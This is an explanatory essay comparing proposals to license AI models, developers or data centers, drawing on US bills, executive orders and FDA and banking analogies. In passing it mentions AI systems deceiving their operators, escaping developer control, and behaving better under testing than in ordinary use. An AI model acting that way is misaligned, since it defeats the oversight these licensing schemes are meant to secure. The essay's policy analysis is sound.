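# Licensing AI data centers or licensing AI developers and models

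## What an AI license is and what it can attach to

A license is a permission that a person or company must obtain before starting an activity. The licensing authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it, or revoke it later. Governments license doctors, airlines and drug makers, and since 2023 politicians, researchers and some AI companies have proposed similar controls on the most powerful AI systems.

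Proposals differ on whether governments should license AI models, the companies that build them, or data centers, the industrial buildings full of computer chips where the work takes place. Among the best-known plans, a 2023 framework from US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would license the developers of advanced models, while the advocacy group ControlAI wants licenses for both models and data centers. Most of the detailed proposals are American, but US legislators have so far preferred milder rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of US state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed and that those that passed stayed close to what companies already did.

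### Licenses and their near relatives

People often use "licensing" for several weaker measures. One is registration, which requires telling the government that a company, model or facility exists but does not require anyone's approval. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a version that she and two colleagues first proposed in 2023. A developer that wanted to deploy an advanced model in a country would disclose how much computing power and data went into it, where the data came from, what safety tests the developer had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The filing would be confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test.

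A registry like this can work much like a license. Under the same proposal, the government could not refuse to register a model, but it could quickly halt one by suspending its registration, because commercial buyers would have to check that registration before using the model. China may have gone further. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in an opinion piece that registration there turned into licensing, with a state veto over which AI products citizens can use.

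Notification is a narrower duty to report a particular event. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training a model above a set size and to share certain safety test results. A company that had reported could continue training the model. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

Voluntary testing requires even less of developers, at least on paper. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under one clause, the section does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement"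 for new models. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement by executive order alone anyway, because a compulsory permit must be based on an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

An emergency stop order is a command to halt something that is already happening or about to happen. Within two weeks of the June 2026 order, the US administration used a stop order to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back the release of GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

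*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, both argue that the voluntary program was really a license. It does have a similar effect, since a developer that expects a stop order has a strong reason to seek consent first. But a licensing law would normally also provide a published standard, an application and a decision that the applicant can challenge. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that as of October the administration had not released the framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered.

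### Who has to prove what

A license differs from a stop order mainly in who bears the burden of proof. A license applicant must satisfy the government before starting, whereas the government must justify a stop order. If the evidence is unclear, an activity that needs a license does not begin, while one subject only to a stop order continues.

A draft US bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 shows how much a government may have to prove before it can block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's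 control. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

Some proposals fall between that bill and a full license. In an earlier policy framework, from June, Anthropic (2026) set out options under which an agency could forbid a developer from deploying further models after certain listed violations. Some of these violations are procedural, such as failing to publish a required risk report or giving the outside evaluator too little time or access. The government would still have to step in to stop a deployment, but it could do so because an evaluation was inadequate, without having to prove that a catastrophe was coming. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts this framework with OpenAI's plan of the same month, which is further from a license because the evaluator could not block deployment.

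In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) class licensing among the measures that prevent harm rather than respond to it. They argue that prevention is worth most when a harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for a remedy. Prevention also places the initial burden on developers, who usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas waiting for harm places it on victims. The drawback is that regulators have to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, they are likely to restrict some harmless ones too.

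Who carries the burden of proof matters more for AI than in most licensed fields. A drug company knows broadly which risks to test for and how to run a clinical trial. Hadfield points out that AI has no comparable established science for measuring a system's risks or reliably reducing them. There may therefore be no agreed way for a license applicant to satisfy the regulator, or for a government seeking a stop order to persuade a judge. Until the tests improve, whichever side carries the burden will probably lose many cases because nobody can settle them.

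### Three things a government could license

The three candidates are:

- A model license, which permits a company to train or release a particular AI model.
- A developer license, which a company that builds advanced models holds for its activities as a whole.
- A facility license, which permits someone to operate a data center or computing cluster above a set capacity.

Each type of license needs a trigger, a measurable fact that brings someone under the law, such as the amount of computation in a training run, a company's annual spending or the capacity of a building. The trigger can differ from what is licensed. Anthropic, for instance, would identify the companies with duties under its framework by combining the computation behind their models with their AI revenue or research spending.

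Other industries often regulate several objects at once. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an aircraft, and an airline needs its own certificate to carry passengers in it. A sound design doesn't guarantee that the airline will maintain the plane or train its pilots. Medical device registration works similarly. Hadfield notes that both the establishments that make or import devices and the specific devices they market must appear on the Food and Drug Administration's register. So a government could license more than one of models, companies and data centers. Because each extra license adds cost and delay, the government has to decide which problems it would address that the others would not.

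### One training run and the companies behind it

Whom would each license reach? It helps to follow a single imaginary model from design to use.

A developer first chooses the model's structure and its data. The model then learns from that data during training, which takes an enormous number of calculations, usually on thousands of specialized chips working together. The developer may refine the result with further rounds of training, which typically cost much less. Once the model is in service, each answer it produces requires more calculation. Running a trained model in this way is called inference.

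Compute is the general word for the processing power behind both stages. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a facility can work. The two are related in the same way as distance and speed:

total FLOP = peak FLOP/s × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

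A regulator cannot tell from a facility's capacity how large a model someone has trained there, so a regulator who wants to know both has to measure both. Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds at a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for clusters and 10²⁶ FLOP for training runs. A cluster at the first threshold, running at full speed, would reach the second in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters fall short of their peak, and at 40% of it the same run would take about 29 days. A cluster half the size could do the same run in twice the time.

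Several businesses are involved in the run. A chip supplier designs and sells the processors, and a separate manufacturer usually makes them. The facility owner holds the building and its power connection. The facility operator installs the machines, keeps them running and controls who can use them. The developer may fill all of these roles except chip maker, or it may be a tenant, running its AI work in a facility operated by someone else. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that Google, Meta and Amazon owned their computing power, while most AI developers rented it. Outside China, they rented mostly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

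The developer knows what it is training and has the test results. The data center's operator may know very little about either, but it can cut off the chips' power or network connection. A model or developer license therefore applies to the company that knows about the model, while a facility license applies to the one that can disconnect the chips. A company that trains models in its own data centers fills both roles. When the developer is a tenant, a facility license would have to require the operator to check on its customers if the government wanted the license to control what they train.

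One training run uses vastly more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues cite industry estimates, all from before 2024, that inference (running a trained model) makes up 60% to 90% of AI workloads. A facility license would therefore cover a lot of ordinary use as well as training. A license only to train would not determine where copies of the finished model later run.

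### Why regulators look to compute

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build a model. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for regulating AI through compute, based on how it differs from data and algorithms.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. For example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking. A building that needs this much power is hard to overlook, and the leading sites are now much larger. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it, and two users cannot use the same processing power at the same moment. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, the supply is concentrated. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier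 AI*, which makes the same basic case.

Data and algorithms have almost none of these properties. Once someone has published a dataset or a method, others can copy it at practically no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. For example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge most of the argument's limits. An operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site. A regulator who found the building still would not know which models were inside, and most data centers mix AI with other work, so the regulator would need reports from the operator. Developers might learn to spread training across many smaller sites. Some specialized models could also be dangerous with little compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

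Even if compute is the easiest thing to regulate, I don't think that alone shows governments should license data centers.

The properties of compute also help with licensing models and developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider verifies the notification before granting access to its machines. The board suggests this could support a licensing system for developers. The developer would hold the license, though the check would take place at the data center.

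Controls this early in the chain are also blunt. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that they work best for harms that do not depend on context, and that such harms are rare in AI. The ability to discuss virology in detail, for example, could help someone develop a weapon or a vaccine, and a facility operator cannot easily tell which. The developer knows more, but also has more reason to present its model favorably.

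The choice between the licenses depends on three things. The first is whether a government can detect a violation and stop it in time. The second is how easily a company could avoid the license, for example by changing its model, its corporate structure or the country where it does its computing. The third is how far the license would protect firms that are already large from potential competitors.

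## How licensing models and developers would work

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short outline for a US law on AI. Licensing was the first of its five parts. The others covered legal liability for harm, exports to adversary countries, transparency, and protections for consumers and children.

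According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with a new, independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models (the senators' example is GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Facial recognition software can be cheap to build, so the high-risk category might cover many companies that never work on anything like GPT-4.

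To get a license, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain four programs: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting of harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggested that state attorneys general might enforce the rules too. It would also report on AI's economic effects and run a public database of models and serious incidents. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, to make it harder for the industry to capture the regulator.

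The senators did not specify whether the license would belong to the company or to the model, but their wording suggests the company. Companies register and seek licenses, and a developer would run the four programs across all its work. Models come in only as information that the company files. However, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, described it in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) as issuing licenses for advanced general-purpose models. If the license belongs to the company, a developer could build its next model without applying again, provided its programs stayed in order, whereas licensing each model would mean that every new one has to wait for a decision.

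They also gave no size threshold, no standard for the testing program and no grounds for refusing or revoking a license. It was unclear whether a company needed the license before training a model or only before releasing it. A short outline can leave these details open, but they would have to be settled before any company could apply for a license. The Center for AI Policy asked for specific criteria, for thresholds that the oversight body could adjust as training became more efficient, and for a fast track for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection systems.

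### The 2025 bill

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2023). The framework never became law, and in September 2025 the two senators introduced a milder bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

Under this bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting these requirements, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, a foreign adversary using the system as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and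 AI systems deceiving their operators. Each developer would get a report on the risks found.

The bill would make testing compulsory but would not create a license, because it sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse a model. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still release the model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) therefore overstated the bill when it described the fines as applying to AI tools that operate without government clearance.

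The bill might work more like a license in practice because it does not define when a developer has finished participating. The department might be able to hold up a release by asking for more tests or material. A court would probably have to decide whether a developer with an unfinished evaluation was breaking the law.

The bill treats licensing as something for the government to study. Within 360 days of the law taking effect, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The Secretary would update it every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

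In two years the senators had gone from proposing a license to proposing to collect the evidence for designing one. Collecting evidence first makes some sense, given Hadfield's point that AI has no established science for measuring a system's risks. But in the meantime the department might find that a model was dangerous and have no power under the bill to stop its release.

Congress has been slow to act even on this version. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in mid-September that the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described a September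 30 hearing at which Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the bill. Hawley used the hearing to promote a separate plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design.

### A model license step by step

Proposals for model licenses differ on when the developer needs permission. In a 2023 paper quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring a license for both development and deployment. Its scheme borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types and would apply to any model whose planned training run exceeds a high compute threshold.

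The developer first applies for permission to train. Its application describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will grow during training. Once the regulator verifies that the developer has put the agreed safety and security measures in place, it authorizes training.

The regulator and the developer work out the tests while the model is training. The regulator writes a list of requirements, called the certification basis, that the model must meet before deployment. For each requirement, the developer proposes an experiment. Suppose the regulator required that a model give no useful help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. The developer might propose giving a team of biologists 200 hours to try to extract such help. The regulator could accept this, or argue that real attackers would have more time.

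This list gives the applicant a standard to meet. If the libertarian Cato Institute is right that no one knows what would make the models affected by the US government's 2026 restrictions on model releases safe enough, those restrictions lacked such a standard.

After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results and compares them with the list. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card. The card states how the developer may deploy the model and comes with instructions for keeping it safe afterward.

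A licensing law also has to account for slow regulators. The 1938 US drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to block an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, when it also began requiring clinical trials. If a license is granted automatically after a deadline, the burden of proof moves back to the government whenever the regulator is slow. Without a deadline, a slow regulator can keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely. Delay is also more damaging in AI than in medicine, because a model that waits 180 days for approval may have fallen well behind its competitors.

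The process would continue after approval, because the regulator may learn something new about the model or the developer may want to change it. After approving a drug, the FDA can require further studies, change the drug's label or take it off the market. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that even this well-established agency struggles to get the follow-up work done. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

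Revoking a model license could be quick if the model runs only on the developer's own servers, since the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, the regulator cannot recall the copies other people have. Allowing publication is therefore close to irreversible, so it would need stronger evidence than allowing access through the developer's own service.

Licensing could give developers a strong reason to comply. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong motive to follow the rules because they can't enter the market without approval, whereas big technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies make most of their profit from their newest products, so they will soon need the regulator's approval again and have reason to stay on good terms with it. I expect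 this incentive to be even stronger in AI, because models go out of date faster than drugs do.

In the United States, a model license would also have to withstand legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, but that this does not rule out regulation. The licensing agency would also have to stay within its legal authority and follow administrative law procedures.

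### What counts as a new model

A license for a model works only if everyone can tell which model it covers. This is fairly easy for drugs, because the molecule stays the same after approval. But an AI developer can train an approved model further, combine it with other models, or connect it to software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that requiring a fresh review for every small change would be unworkable. Looser criteria could easily miss the changes that matter, because nobody is sure which technical features create the risk.

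A system can become more capable without any change to the model. Many current models do better on hard problems when they have more time to work on them, so a developer could improve an approved model's performance just by using more compute for each answer.

Customers and other companies can modify models too. Carpenter and Ezell note that this also makes it harder to learn from experience. Regulators can pool results from thousands of patients who take the same drug, but if thousands of companies use differently modified versions of a model, regulators may learn little about the other versions from an accident with one.

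Drug regulators have faced a version of this problem. In 1937 a US company began selling sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat, as a liquid. Only the preparation was new. The company had checked the liquid's taste, look and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The disaster led to the 1938 law.

A licensing rule could avoid relying on the definition by requiring a new review whenever a change made the model substantially more capable, however the developer had produced the gain. The developer would have to retest the model after each significant change and report the result. It would therefore be the first to judge whether it needed a new license, and it would have an interest in deciding that it didn't.

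### Risks before release

A license to deploy comes too late to prevent some dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a model develops a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving its developers, it will probably do so during training, when its abilities are hardest to assess. A thief can also copy an unreleased model's weights and use them. Carpenter and Ezell contrast such a model with a drug that fails in trials, which poses little risk sitting on a shelf. They suggest that regulators might therefore need to approve large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centers where regulated models are trained and stored.

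The training authorization in *Certified Safe* is meant to deal with this, but the regulator has to grant it before there is a model to test. The regulator can inspect the developer's security, but it has only the developer's forecast of the model's abilities. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating those abilities again at checkpoints during the run, to see how predictable the progress is. That seems worth doing even without a license, but it would be most useful if the regulator could pause a run that departed from the forecast.

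Models that a company uses only internally are another problem. The senators' 2025 bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own staff would probably still have to take part in the testing program, but the ban on deployment would not apply. The developer could use the model to write its software, run its security, design its next model or, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, make money on the financial markets.

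*Certified Safe* treats unapproved internal use as a violation and lists it first among the scheme's enforcement problems. Carpenter and Ezell explain that unapproved drugs are hard to sell at scale because insurers usually pay only for recognized products from licensed providers. But an AI company using its own model has no outside buyer or insurer to check whether it has a license, so the regulator would have to depend on inspections, employees who come forward, and records of computing use.

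Governments could also monitor internal use without licensing it. At the September 2026 hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations by embedded evaluators during a model's development and internal use. This would give the government better information, but the government would still need a separate power to stop the work.

### Regulating the company instead

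To address these problems, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of individual models. They argue about what should trigger regulation but take no position on the duties it should impose, mentioning possibilities that range from disclosure to the intensive oversight of nuclear power plants, which includes site-specific operating licenses. So they have not argued for a developer license, although someone designing one could use their trigger.

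Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and once a drug has shipped, the manufacturer can rarely do anything that makes it more dangerous, so it makes sense to regulate the product. A bank provides a continuing service, and a failure in its internal processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. US law therefore regulates many financial institutions as companies, with duties that depend on features such as their size. Similarly, a widely used AI model faces new attacks all the time, and whether it stays safe depends on what the developer does every day.

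I find the comparison persuasive, but the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the FDA also inspects factories and requires companies to report harmful side effects. Supervising banks also takes a lot of work and does not always succeed. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter. Supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but failed to test for a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI supervisor would have far fewer companies to watch (Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten at the US frontier), but its examiners could also fail to anticipate a scenario that matters.

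They suggest that the law cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on general-purpose models, meaning those intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, would count. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and they say a law could instead count only spending on compute or combine several measures.

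The main attraction of a spending trigger is stability, because the list of companies that can spend $1 billion a year on AI changes more slowly than training methods do and is easier for legislators to follow. It also avoids the growing difficulty of deciding which computation counts as training, a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about California's vetoed bill SB 1047. They recognize that a company might split itself up to stay below the threshold, but think courts already have good tools for dealing with that.

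A law could also mix the two approaches by applying to any company that has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and regulating that company's activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as a sensible intermediate step. Some US legislators have since moved toward company-based rules. The requirements of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, include independent audits and incident reports and would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

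### Risks that a model rule misses

Some dangers come from a developer's conduct and have little to do with any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that guards an important algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. The company might also fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such things.

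Other dangers come from several models working together. A developer might run hundreds of small models at once, each below the legal threshold but very capable as a group. Or it might combine a model that is excellent at acting on its own but can't provide dangerous information about biology with a weaker model that can. Each might pass a review alone even though the two together could pose a serious risk.

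A model license could probably cover more of this than Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples suggest. A regulator could permit training only if the company has good security and vets its staff, and *Certified Safe* does make security a condition. But conditions on one model would do much less to protect an algorithm that the company hasn't yet used in a licensed model, and they would be a poor fit for combinations that include unlicensed models. These seem to me the best reasons for having company-level rules.

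Regulating the company also makes the definition of a new model less important. A developer would report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems. It would file an extra report when it made a major decision likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

This works well for disclosure, but less well for licensing. If a law required permission before each major decision, someone would have to define "major", which would revive many of the arguments about what counts as a new model. Mistakes would also matter more, because a developer that misjudged a change would have released something without a license, whereas under a reporting rule it would only have told the government a few months late.

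The alternative is to give the company a general license and supervise it continuously, with no separate approval for each model. This is close to the more natural reading of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. The regulator would check that the company's testing program was sound and then let the company apply it. Revoking a model license removes one model from the market, but revoking a developer license could shut down every service the company offers, including those that hospitals and other businesses depend on. A regulator might hesitate to do that over a single bad release, so a workable developer license would also need smaller penalties, such as suspending the company's right to train or release new models while existing ones keep running.

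### If dangerous models spread beyond the largest firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a serious objection to their own proposal. Dangerous abilities might spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon. A law that covered only the developers that spend the most would then miss many dangerous models.

Suppose a licensing law applies once a company spends $1 billion developing a model, and the cost of matching a given model's abilities halves every year. In three years, a company could match the abilities of a model that costs $1 billion today for $125 million, and the law wouldn't apply. Legislators could lower the threshold, but each time they would bring in more companies and gradually lose the advantage of having only a few to supervise.

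Some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's evidence strengthens the objection. Arguing against compute thresholds, they observe that OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. If small models catch up that quickly, a spending threshold may soon become outdated too. OpenAI built both models, so this doesn't show that a small company could have done the same. But Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, had copied o1's approach by the time they published in July 2025, less than a year after o1's release. A US developer license would not have covered DeepSeek's work in China.

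They reply that the most advanced developers would still pose distinctive risks, so company-based regulation would remain necessary even if it was no longer enough. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They do recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly by using frontier models for defense.

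I think the reply is right, but it changes what a developer license is for. The license could give society time to prepare after a leading developer reaches a dangerous ability and before many others do, but it could not keep that ability out of circulation permanently. Its value depends on the length of that gap. Two years might be enough to improve defenses against a known kind of cyberattack, but three months probably would not be.

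A model license triggered by training compute has much the same weakness, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would fit the problem more closely and could apply to a company of any size. But a developer would come under the law only after discovering that its model was dangerous, which, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, gives it a reason not to check. The regulator would also still have to find the small developers. The spread of dangerous models is therefore a problem for both kinds of license and gives little reason to license models rather than companies.

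### What studies of approval regulation conclude

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Ezell examined whether the FDA's approach would transfer to AI. Under what they call "approval regulation," a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The testing requirement and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. Companies follow the testing rules because they need approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers.

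They find that this depends on conditions that are easy to take for granted in medicine. The regulator can identify both the product and the company behind it, and can see that development and testing are taking place. There are few enough companies for the regulator to track, and doctors and insurers help enforce the rules.

The most important condition is an established way to measure risk, which Hadfield also found missing in AI. Doctors can detect liver damage, for example, so a drug trial with enough patients gives a reasonable estimate of how often the drug causes it. Some of the worst possibilities for AI have never occurred, so there are no past cases from which to estimate their probability. Testers tend to try the scenarios they have already thought of, and a model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

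Carpenter and Ezell judge that the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI are enforcing the rules and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. Frontier training runs are so large that compute providers may be able to notice one that the developer has not reported, which would help with enforcement. A government could also start with lighter measures, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them. US drug regulation developed this way. From 1906, the federal government could remove bad drugs from the market, but it had no general power to review new drugs before sale until the 1930s.

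Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, are more skeptical of licensing. They examine whether the government has the technical means and the institutions to carry out four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Stanford HAI's summary of their work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, explains that licensing needs a dedicated agency, along with clear eligibility criteria or standards for pre-release tests, and that creating these would take months, if not years. A badly designed license could also make the public less safe by impeding useful safety research. The summary adds that many of these concerns apply to the other three proposals, so a government that chose a milder policy would still face many of them.

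These findings are a bigger problem for model licenses than for developer licenses. A regulator has to judge whether a model is safe enough before licensing it, and that is where the science is weakest. With developers, it can start with things that are easier to check, such as whether the company protects its model weights, reports incidents and lets outside testers in. A company could do all of this and still build something dangerous, so the regulator would eventually need better tests of the models too, but it could start work before those tests existed.

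Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if the worst AI risks are as severe as some researchers fear, governments that start small may not get the chance to learn from their mistakes. Drug regulation improved partly through disasters such as the one in 1937, but the country could still change its laws afterward. Because of this risk, some researchers favor strict AI rules from the start, even though regulators do not yet have good tests to base them on.

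## How licensing data centers would work

Like a developer license, a facility license can start with conditions that an inspector can check today, such as the number of chips, the locks on the doors, and whether the operator can disconnect a customer. It also has the same weakness, because a secure and well-run data center can still house a dangerous model.

Microsoft, which would have needed such licenses itself, made one of the earliest detailed proposals in *Governing AI*, a policy paper from May 2023. The paper endorsed a licensing system for highly capable models, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for in Congress the week before. It argued that enforcing this system would also require licensing data center operators. Developers could then deploy their licensed models only in licensed data centers, whether their own or someone else's. Microsoft already provided computing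 for another developer's models. It had built a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 GPUs (the specialized chips that do most AI work) exclusively for OpenAI, which used it to develop GPT-4.

The paper is inconsistent about whether developers would also have to train their models in licensed data centers. Its diagram of the proposed system covers training and deployment, but its commitment on data centers mentions only testing and deployment. This matters because a thief can steal a model before its developer deploys it.

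### Applying and passing inspection

The company that will run the machines would normally apply for the license. It would tell the regulator where the facility is, who owns it, how many chips of each type it will hold, where its power comes from and who its tenants will be.

A law could require permission to build a data center, to operate one, or both. US nuclear regulators have traditionally issued a construction permit first and an operating license later. An early review lets the regulator ask for changes, such as separate secure areas for different tenants, while they are still cheap to make. But the operating license matters more, since it can also cover data centers that already exist.

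Either review would have to be quick. The real estate firm Phoenix Investors bought a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in late 2023 and had leased it to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, by March 2024 (Ritter and Kirk, 2025, *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers*). xAI has run it as a data center since June 2024 (CoStar News, *Musk's rocket firm buys flagship Memphis data center for AI projects*). A six-month review would have taken about twice as long as xAI took to get from the lease to a working data center.

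The same site shows how equipment can start running before it has permits. E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* reports that more than 30 gas turbines powered the data center when it opened. They ran for nearly a year without pollution controls or Clean Air Act permits, which environmental groups have argued in a lawsuit was illegal. Similarly, a data center could already be serving customers while an AI regulator is still reviewing its application. To prevent this, the regulator would need the power to keep the chips switched off until it had made a decision.

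Microsoft suggested that applicants should have to show adequate cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and perhaps compliance with export controls. The security conditions are the easiest to specify. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that US data centers handling health records or military data already have to take physical and cybersecurity precautions. They suggest that a government could enforce similar rules for AI by chartering or registering providers, much as a US bank needs a charter before it can accept federally insured deposits. The developer would still have to protect its own systems, because a secure data center is little help if one of the developer's employees gives away a password.

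Microsoft used "safety architecture" mainly to mean a way for the operator to intervene when the developer's own controls fail. It compared this to the brake that catches an elevator when the cable breaks. An inspector could test the safeguard by asking the operator to disconnect a group of machines and timing how long it took. Microsoft was especially concerned about AI that controls critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, and thought this AI should run only in licensed facilities. A power company could build its own facility and get a license for it instead of renting from a large cloud company.

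An inspection can soon go out of date, because an operator can install faster chips without changing the building. The license would therefore need to state a maximum computing capacity, and the operator would have to apply again before exceeding it.

### Checking the tenants

Banks have to verify who their customers are, assess how risky each one is, and watch for suspicious transactions. Microsoft proposed adapting this principle, usually called "know your customer", to AI. A data center operator would establish who a tenant was and what it planned to do with the chips, and then check whether its use matched that plan. Suppose a tenant said it wanted to run a customer service chatbot, but used thousands of chips together for two months in a pattern typical of training. Under one option in Microsoft's paper, the operator would have to report any use of compute consistent with a large training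 run, without having to prove that the tenant had done anything wrong, and the regulator would investigate.

If the country also licensed models or developers, the operator could ask to see a tenant's license before giving the tenant access. This is how Microsoft's two kinds of license would work together.

For some sensitive uses, Microsoft thought the cloud operator should also know who was using the tenant's model. It did not specify which company should collect this information. The developer is usually better placed to do so because it has its users' account and payment details, while the operator may see only traffic.

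Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles. As *securers*, providers protect models and data from theft. As *record keepers*, they record who uses their machines and how much. As *verifiers*, they check customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a training run is large enough to need reporting. As *enforcers*, they restrict access for customers who break the rules. Airlines already do similar work for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to certain people.

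Heim and colleagues say these roles would complement rather than replace rules for developers. They describe their plan as a conceptual model, parts of which need more work before any government could adopt it. Its main practical advantage is that a few providers serve many AI companies and can identify the customers that use enough computing power to matter, while most customers would use far less.

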